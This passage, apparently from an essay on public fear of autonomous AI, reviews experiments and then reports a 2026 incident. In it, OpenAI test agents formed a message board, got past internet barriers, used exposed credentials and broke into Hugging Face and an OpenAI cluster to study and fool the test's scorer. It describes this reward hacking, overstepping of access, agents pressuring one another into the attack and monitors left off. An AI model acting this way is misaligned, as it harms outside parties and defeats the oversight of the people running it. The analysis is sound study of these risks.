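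This is much closer to the engineer's sense of autonomy than Corion's sudden interest in the wind. Stapels and Eyssel expected that it would make students ambivalent, meaning that they would have strong positive and negative reactions at once. They measured this in two ways. First they asked for positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home and put the numbers of each, P and N, into a formula:

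(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

A student who lists three positive and three negative thoughts scores 3, while one who lists five positive and one negative scores −1. Greater autonomy did not change this score or increase the number of negative thoughts.

They then asked students directly how torn they felt. The average was 4.27 out of 7 for the more autonomous robot and 3.96 for the less autonomous one, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for how readily each student used new technology. Students liked the more autonomous robot better (5.18 against 4.76) and trusted it no less. They were equally willing to live with either robot, but only about a quarter of all the students wanted VIVA in their home.

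The students' fears were mostly practical. They mentioned privacy and data security 143 times and the loss of their own autonomy 81 times, for example by becoming dependent on the robot. The researchers counted only 22 mentions of the robot as a realistic threat. One of these was the "danger of becoming autonomous", although half the students had just seen the robot described as very autonomous. Like one of the employees in the Finnish study, this student seems to have meant something beyond working without commands.

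Students gave VIVA similar autonomy ratings whichever description they read, averaging 4.55 out of 7 in one group and 4.18 in the other, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. This limits what the experiment can show, since a stronger contrast might have produced more fear. Answers to the questions about liking were also not very consistent with one another. Still, the experiment gives no sign that ordinary independence in the home makes a robot frightening, and it suggests that people may like a robot that doesn't need constant instructions.

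Human features can also increase trust in an autonomous machine. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some sat in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some sat in one that also had a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the self-driving car more when it had these human features.

This comes closer than the Corion experiments to the comparison that part (b) needs, because both self-driving cars worked without a driver but only one seemed like someone, and that one was less worrying. A supporter of part (b) could reply that a pleasant voice suggests a helpful companion, whereas takeover fear requires a will that might oppose its owner. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim to say that people are afraid because they expect the machine's mind to have bad intentions, not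 because it seems to have a mind.

Ladak and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral concern for machines. They asked 1,163 Americans to compare pairs of artificial beings and choose which would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings varied in 11 features, including how far they behaved autonomously, without needing human control. Greater autonomy made harming a being seem more wrong, as did each of the other features. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from features that suggest good intentions or sensitivity to others, such as cooperation, moral judgement and recognising emotions.

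People who read that Corion was autonomous reacted similarly. Although the description made them slightly more afraid of AI, they also agreed more strongly with statements such as that robots and AIs deserve respect. By the same calculation as before, the effect on agreement was about 0.24 in the fourth experiment, roughly twice the effect on perceived harm.

### Whose interests the machine serves

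Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, measured belief in conspiracy theories about AI, such as that it intentionally collects information to monitor and control humanity. This outcome is closer to takeover fear than most of the others. In a survey of 300 Americans, those who thought AI could operate without human help believed such theories more strongly (a correlation of 0.32). Their views of AI's intelligence made no significant difference.

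Three experiments tested whether autonomy was the cause. In one, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, a fictional program that recommends products in a shopping app. The researchers varied whether it needed instructions from its users and whether it served the users' interests or those of the app's developers. Belief in the conspiracy theories averaged 3.74 on a seven-point scale when ShopWise needed no instructions, compared with 2.83 when it did. The effect appeared again in an experiment with a fictional banking chatbot and in another with 797 people in the United States and China who read a revised version of the ShopWise text.

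These effects are larger than those on perceived harm in the Corion experiments, but they do not reflect only fear of machines. Some of the statements described plots by governments or companies using AI, and others described plots by AI itself. The answers were so closely related that Zhao and colleagues combined them into a single score. Someone who became suspicious of the company behind ShopWise, but not of the program, would therefore score higher. The average also stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every autonomous condition, so people had become less sure that the theories were false but were not convinced that they were true.

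The descriptions of the autonomous programs also raised the possibility of an invasion of privacy, since a shopping program that needs no instructions has to get its information about customers from somewhere. Ratings of ShopWise's autonomy differed by only about a quarter of the scale, from 3.19 to 4.63, whereas Corion's differed by nearly two-thirds. Yet ShopWise's autonomy raised the perceived threat to society by 0.65 points, slightly more than the half-point rise in perceived harm that Corion's produced. Concern about privacy may explain this. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but fear does not seem to increase in proportion to perceived autonomy.

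Overall, whose interests the program served mattered about as much as its autonomy. In the American and Chinese experiment, the perceived threat to society was 3.48 when the program worked for the developers and 2.51 when it worked for its users, a difference about twice as large as the one autonomy made. The banking chatbot experiment had a similar result, but autonomy mattered more in the first shopping experiment. Many participants evidently thought about the people behind the machine without anyone explaining the word "autonomy" to them.

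Chinese participants rated the program as more autonomous than Americans did but believed the conspiracy theories less, which fits poorly with a simple claim that the idea of autonomy drives fear. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues traced part of this difference in belief to the Chinese participants' weaker concerns about privacy. Americans may therefore have been more suspicious of the program, despite considering it less autonomous, because they worried more about what someone would do with their data.

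## The AI incidents of 2026 and public opinion

In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Unlike the invented cases of Corion and ShopWise, this incident involved real machines acting against the wishes of the people in charge, so it can test part (c) of the framing claim, that little reason for fear would remain once people stopped mistaking machine autonomy for human autonomy.

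### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Two of them took part in the break-in: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. ExploitGym gives an agent a piece of software and a specific weakness in it, which the agent must use to reach a hidden piece of data called the flag. Reaching the flag proves that the agent got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

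On 8 July some of the agents began leaving messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI later invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They got past the barriers blocking their internet access, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

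Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

Other laboratories had similar trouble. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of unauthorised message boards among other companies' agents. The OpenAI case is especially useful for studying motive because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted.

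### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag without breaking into anything, but they inferred from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

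The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason for joining. This was the main reason for about 60, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts was the main reason for about 30. Helping other agents was a reason for 21. None of the listed motives resembled revenge or a wish to be free of people. These counts are rough because an AI program sorted the reasons and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully.

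The attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents came closer to pursuing an assigned task beyond its permitted scope than to setting a final goal of their own, but that description doesn't fit exactly. OpenAI had assigned them to capture the flag through one particular weakness, and the instructions ruled out other methods. The agents instead pursued a passing mark. An agent that can do its task properly doesn't have to choose between completing the task as assigned and getting a passing mark, but many of these agents couldn't. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way.

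OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. If the agents had wanted freedom for its own sake, more agents with solvable tasks would probably have turned up on the board.

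OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the preference for a passing mark to training, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts so that it repeats them. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It managed to copy the original into its answer, and the training process rewarded the copying. OpenAI found that such cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, became more common during the training that produced the research model. If that explanation is right, the rewards people set produced an aim that nobody at the company chose, as some AI researchers have long said could happen. This is OpenAI's account of its own training, though, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose.

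Agents also took on goals from one another. One noted, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Some ran experiments for the group that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, and one got permission to do so only on the condition that it accept "permadeath". This only partly fits the instrumental argument. The agents gathered credentials and access useful for many purposes, as Omohundro would expect, but some gave up their own chance of success. These agents often reasoned that they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and expected the scorer to disqualify them.

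Early accounts made the agents sound more innocent than the transcripts do. In July, Fortune (2026) said the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents had written that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded, "We should continue." Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

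A few agents refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

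For these findings, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They warn that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

### The decisions people made

The attack grew out of a habit agents had developed in May of leaving notes in the software service. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access.

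OpenAI describes two more warnings. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but they had not understood what the message board was for. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board within about a day.

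OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. It gave some agents enough computing time to run for days, and agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board. The company already had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run them on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

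These decisions support Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint that talk of autonomous machines hides the people around them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both concentrate on what the company missed. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software setup it uses for ChatGPT, and their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The figure is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but it suggests that people's choices about the setup can make the same model far less dangerous.

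The goal-based concern also gains support, because the agents harmed an outside company without any wish to rebel, by pursuing a passing mark further than anyone wanted. People can find this worrying without believing that the agents had free will. Part (c) depends on the power to intervene, which is of little use to people who don't know they need it. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. By then, most of those on the message board had stopped running, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Meanwhile OpenAI, which could have stopped all of them, didn't know that its agents were responsible. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

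The incident fell far short of a takeover. OpenAI began shutting the tests down soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July, so people could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. The company also reported no effect on its customers' data. The independent investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot", and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

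The case therefore counts against part (c) in its general form, because a reason for concern remains after the supposed confusion is removed. It gives much less support to the expectation that machines will one day rule people. People can also consistently blame the company and worry about the machines. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company described the breach as a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) as much as a failure of security.

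### "Rogue", "escaped" and "accidental"

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, using the phrase "security incident during model evaluation" in the headline. In its technical report, it wrote that the models "circumvented controls" and that their actions were "unintended". Journalists used more dramatic language. In August, Fortune (2026) called it a "rogue AI incident", and Axios wrote of models "breaking out of their testing environments". MLex, a news service for lawyers and regulators, reported that models had "escaped" (*OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

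"Escaped" can suggest a prisoner who wants to get out, like Ava in *Ex Machina*. But security engineers also use the word for any program that gets outside the area meant to contain it, so a specialist may not picture a prisoner. "Rogue" is harder to defend as a technical term, since it suggests a bad character and the agents were after a test score. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the event an "accidental attack", which instead understates how deliberate it was. It was an accident for OpenAI, but the agents planned it in detail and divided up the work.

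The technical accounts also contain human-like language. OpenAI wrote that the agents "set their sights on" its internal networks and that some of them "walked away" from the group. Wijk and colleagues describe "peer altruism" and "great excitement". Some of this language came from the agents, which called themselves a "collective" and greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" Models learn from human writing, so such phrases are weak evidence of an inner life. Still, someone who read only the technical reports could imagine the agents as a group of conspirators, so journalists are at most partly responsible for that picture.

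The word "rogue" also appears in the Quinnipiac University Poll's September release, which opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", although the phrase is not part of a question. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times on a different survey, describes the risk that AI could evade human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". Neither survey tested whether such wording makes people more afraid.

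### Opinion before and after the summer

If the incidents alarmed the public, repeated polls should show a change after July, and the Reuters/Ipsos figures seem to show one. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest share since pollsters began asking the question in March.

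The rise is small, however. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll had about as many, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The August poll also came after OpenAI had admitted its part in the breach, so comparing the two polls misses people's first reaction. It shows only what changed afterwards, when OpenAI and the investigators published their reports, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity, and AI companies called for a slowdown. Most respondents (69%) had followed the news about the slowdown.

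Quinnipiac's results cover a longer period and suggest the opposite. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%, which the pollsters call little changed. So nearly all of the increase came before the summer's incidents, and the poll shows no rise after them.

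Other worries about AI were also growing that year. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, had become an issue in the coming elections, and 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Two worries that have little to do with machines disobeying were already common in August 2025, when 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could permanently put too many people out of work and 77% feared that people would use it to cause political chaos (The Daily Star, *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*).

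The incidents may have affected public opinion even though the Quinnipiac figure stayed flat. Quinnipiac's question was about daily life, and someone may fear what AI will do to humanity while finding it useful at work. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH. The incidents could also have made some people more worried while others grew used to AI, leaving the average unchanged.

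The 57% and September's 39% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that opinion fell sharply within weeks. In the October poll, 42% said AI was good for society, so nearly everyone took a side. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 11% called AI's effect positive, and half the respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Many of those people would presumably have chosen "bad" or "good" if they had been pressed to decide.

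Even a clear rise in September would have been hard to explain, because the possible causes are connected. OpenAI called the breach a warning shot and cited it as a reason to slow parts of its research. Someone who became worried after hearing an executive call for a slowdown may therefore have been reacting indirectly to the breach. Worries about work may also affect how people judge the rest of AI's effects. CBS News found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects too, though the poll can't show which attitude came first.

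A pollster could have isolated the effect of the breach only by questioning the same people shortly before and after 21 July, ideally about loss of control specifically. An experiment could still test whether reading about what the agents did makes people more afraid, and whether saying that the agents "escaped" rather than "circumvented controls" changes the effect.
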